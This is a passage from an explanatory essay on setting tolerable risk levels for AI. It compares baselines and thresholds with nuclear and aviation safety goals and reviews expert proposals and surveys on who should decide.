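If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the break-in rate to 15%, the loss is $30 million, so AI adds $20 million. If better defences then halve both break-in rates, the baseline falls from $10 million to $5 million, the loss with AI falls to $15 million, and AI adds only $10 million. An analyst can thus update the defences while still leaving AI out of the baseline, which they couldn't do using old records alone.

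The answer can be no more reliable than the estimates behind it, and experts have to supply many of them. The cybersecurity study also compares a world in which AI gives attackers no significant benefit with one in which all attackers use it fully. This comparison estimates how much risk AI could add in total, but measuring the risk added by one more release would require another estimate for a world with the models already available.

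Some risks don't exist without AI, so their baseline is zero and the whole risk is added risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats loss of control over AI separately for this reason. A rule that allows a 5% increase over the baseline doesn't work for these risks, because 5% of zero is zero.

Which alternative to compare a model with is a policy choice that should depend on the decision, and neither observation nor a causal model can determine it. A regulator who wants to know whether AI has made biological weapons too easy to build needs a comparison with a fixed year, while a company that wants to know what it would achieve by withholding one model has to consider what attackers can already use.

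It seems best to use a fixed baseline to decide when a model has crossed a threshold, and a moving one only to help choose the response. Whatever level of harm people decide to tolerate, the total increase in risk since the year of the fixed baseline should also have a limit. Otherwise, the responses could weaken a little with every release.

The reference year should be one for which someone has measured what people could do. Earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work were rare and had at most about ten participants, so there is no good record of how novices would have done with the tools of 2021. The results of Hong's control group now provide a record for the internet of 2025.

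## How is the tolerable level of risk itself decided?

A trial can show that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 6% to 9%, but not whether that increase is too much. That depends on what people value and what other risks they accept. On those grounds, they can argue that a limit of one death per million people a year is too strict or too lax, but no experiment could show that it is mistaken. In this respect, a risk limit differs from a physical standard such as the temperature of steam at a fixed pressure, because careful experiments would eventually reveal if that temperature varied.

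Koessler and colleagues find that regulators mainly set the tolerable level of risk in three ways. They look at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copy limits from other industries, or weigh costs against benefits.

### Nuclear power

For decades, US regulators approved nuclear reactors without saying how much risk remained. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nobody had a method for calculating the risk from the usual type of reactor until 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety called for numerical goals.

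The committee compared nuclear power with coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee proposed 10 delayed cancer deaths as the upper limit for a nuclear plant producing the same amount, and fewer than two as the goal.

Engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, proposed two alternative limits on later cancer deaths from an accident that happens once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). One limit allowed 100 deaths and the other only 0.1. The engineers described this thousandfold difference as a choice between two policies on risk.

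In 1986 the Commission settled on two goals. People living near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk", and the risk to society should be no greater than that from competing ways of generating electricity, or at least comparable. It then put numbers on them:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
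- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

If a person's chance of dying in some other accident is 5 in 10,000 a year, the first limit is 5 in 10 million. Because the limit depends on the risk of other accidents, it would become twice as strict if roads and workplaces became twice as safe, even if reactors stayed the same.

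The Commission chose 0.1% because it seemed low enough that people living near a plant would not be especially concerned about it. The Commission added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

Engineers also needed limits they could apply to a reactor's design. The Commission's staff came to use two. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the containment building should fail in no more than one in ten of those accidents. Together these allow a containment failure after core damage once in

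10,000 × 10 = 100,000 reactor-years

Engineers estimate such rates by combining the failure rates of parts. Suppose a reactor needs emergency cooling once every ten years, and each of its two pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail when needed once every 10 × 100 × 100 = 100,000 years. This method lets engineers estimate the rate of an accident that has never happened.

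The Commission had also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Its staff worked for years on a definition of a large release. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve, and the Commission let them stop trying to define it. A limit derived from a tolerated level of risk can therefore end up far from that level.

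In 1990 the Commission said its calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements for individual plants, and it used the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were adequate. The 1983 version of the policy left out sabotage because the Commission had no basis for measuring that risk. This makes the policy an awkward precedent for AI, where deliberate misuse is one of the main concerns.

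### Aviation

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours applies to each type of failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the arithmetic. The overall aim is less than one accident caused by an aircraft's systems in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has 100 possible failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is

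1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour

The figure of 100 conditions is an assumption. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would average one accident every 2 million hours, five times the intended rate.

Nobody can test the limit for a single failure condition just by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 333 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers therefore calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts. But the same fleet flies 10 million hours in a little over three years, so its accident record can show whether the overall aim is realistic.

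Calculation doesn't replace judgement. *AC 25.1309-1A*, a 1988 guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes numerical probabilities as support for experienced engineers and a supplement to tests.

### How much the limits vary

British nuclear regulators use two limits. If a plant exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, the risk is unacceptable, and if it is below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics call this rule vague and say it can encourage excessive caution, but it avoids treating a risk just below a single limit as completely acceptable.

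Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that figure than it looks because, as Koessler and colleagues note, most regulators seem to have reviewed and copied existing limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

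Maritime regulators tried to calculate a limit on tolerable risk. They used aviation, which has good accident statistics, to estimate how much benefit society expects for each death it accepts, and applied the same ratio to shipping, with benefit measured by company revenue. For AI, measuring benefit by revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries, which may never appear in the developer's accounts.

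### What AI developers can't copy

Copying a limit is most reasonable when the same kind of evidence can show that the limit is met. The European aviation regulator plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to some electric air taxis, which, like airplanes, have parts that engineers can test. An AI company could adopt the same number, but it would have no comparable way to show that its model met the limit.

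There is little data on past AI incidents, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. The information needed to estimate risk is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and society's weak points.

The combined failure rate of AI safeguards is also harder to calculate than that of pumps. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, only 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests gets past both, but if the second filter misses everything the first misses, 1 in 100 does. Attackers will look for requests that both filters miss, and once they find one they can use it repeatedly.

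### From a tolerated risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies derive capability thresholds from a tolerated level of risk. To do this, a company has to estimate how likely a capability is to cause harm. They observe that companies have mostly asked only whether a capability could cause a catastrophe.

An example with invented numbers shows how the derivation works. Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of biological attack 20 times a year and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. A regulator decides to tolerate an increase of 0.01 a year. If the number of attempts stays the same, a model may raise the chance of success by at most

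0.01/20 = 0.0005

This is 0.05 percentage points, so the chance of success may rise from 0.1% to 0.15%.

Testers can't directly measure how much a model raises the chance that a biological attack succeeds, because they can't stage attacks. Suppose an attack requires several steps, and the model helps with only one, at which novices succeed 10% of the time without it. If the tolerable level of risk allows the whole attack to become 1.5 times as likely to succeed, success at this step can rise to 15%. A model reaches the capability threshold if it raises novices' success at this step from 10% to 15%.

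The result depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Attempts a year | Tolerated rise in success | Tolerated success at the step | People needed in each group of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 points | 60% | 10 to 20 |
| 20 | 0.05 points | 15% | about 680 |
| 200 | 0.005 points | 10.5% | about 58,000 |

The last column shows roughly how large a trial must be to have an 80% chance of detecting the tolerated rise. The trial by Hong and colleagues had about 77 people in each group, which is more than enough for the first row but far too few for the others. A better estimate of how many people attempt such attacks could therefore matter more than a better test of the model. Governments are more likely than companies to have such an estimate.

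The model could also change the number of attempts. If it made an attack look easier and attempts rose from 20 to 30, the expected number of successes would rise by 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. That would use up the whole allowance even if the model didn't make any attempt more likely to succeed.

Because these estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues want companies to consider them in decisions but not rely on them alone. If an estimate exceeded the tolerated risk, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too risky if the capability is very beneficial or the estimate looks unreliable. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but almost any AI risk estimate looks unreliable, so a company could nearly always use this exception.

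Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates of risk. One remedy is to ask different assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor sees how their answer affects the final decision.

### What experts have proposed

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They propose sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards planned for each tier in advance. They think numerical estimates may work for cyberattacks, since there are records of past attacks and small harms will probably appear before large ones. For risks nobody can quantify, they would define tiers by scenarios or, if that fails too, by capabilities.

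They also want safety margins that grow with the measurement error and the severity of the tier. In the example above, if testers' estimates could be off by 0.03 percentage points, a regulator might require action at an estimated rise of 0.02 points instead of 0.05.

Schuett and colleagues, who carried out their survey with OECD staff, asked experts how to justify risk thresholds. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average answers were:

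| Basis for a risk threshold | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Limits in other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

None of these got strong support. The experts were also fairly worried that limits from other industries might not suit AI (0.82). They agreed only mildly that companies should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.54), and those from the private sector were slightly against it on average. The average was exactly 0 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release.

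Jonas Schuett co-wrote all three of these works, so the Oxford memo's support for quantitative risk limits isn't independent of the earlier proposal. The survey respondents, a much wider group, were noticeably less enthusiastic.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

Kasirzadeh, who faulted Anthropic for not justifying its definition of a catastrophe, asks why the line should fall at 10,000 deaths and not 100,000. She points out that whoever picks the number gains power over how society values human life. A company could argue for a higher number so that its own system falls into a lower risk category.

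Anthropic's figures for deaths and damage described only how bad an event would be. To turn them into a limit on risk, Anthropic would also have had to state the highest probability of such an event that it would accept.

The best reason to state an explicit number, even a rough one, is that people can dispute it. Caputo and colleagues write that defining an unacceptable level of risk "sharpens the debate". Koessler and colleagues add that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they state it.

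The history of the nuclear limits supports this reply. The 1983 policy applied the cancer limit to everyone within 50 miles of a plant. During a two-year trial, reviewers recommended 10 miles instead, and the final policy adopted that distance because most of the significant radiation exposure would occur within it. Averaging over 50 miles would have included many people who faced little risk. Reviewers could find this problem only because the Commission had written down a distance instead of just promising "no significant additional risk".

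But the Commission had also set a trial period, invited public comments and let people outside the industry challenge its numbers. Critics have much less influence over a company that publishes a number and can change it whenever it likes. Without outside scrutiny, people can mistake an arbitrary limit for a scientific one because it is precise. Kasirzadeh wants international working groups to develop and publish the reasons for the limits, including how often to review them.

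### Who should decide

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, though they encourage companies to start experimenting with them. Caputo and colleagues also think governments and the public should decide how much risk to accept. The public bears the combined risk from all AI companies, and competition gives each company a reason to take less care over safety.

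The surveyed experts firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), even just until governments take over (−1.03). They also leaned against governments acting alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They favored input from academics (1.43) more than input from the general public (0.66), and some doubted that the public knew enough to contribute usefully.

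That doubt applies more to estimating a risk than to deciding whether to accept it. Someone can have a reasonable view on whether one extra attack per century is acceptable without knowing how to test a model. US nuclear regulators partly followed this division. Engineers developed the estimates and proposed limits, while workshops brought in public interest groups and academics from several fields. A public body with legal authority then made the decision.

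Someone also needs to set a limit for the whole AI industry. If five companies each followed the invented rule above and their models' effects added up, together they could cause 0.05 extra attacks a year, or one every 20 years instead of one every 100. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by starting with a total and dividing it among failure conditions. A government could do the same for AI companies within its borders. But people can use a model to attack another country, so governments would also have to agree on how to divide the total among themselves.
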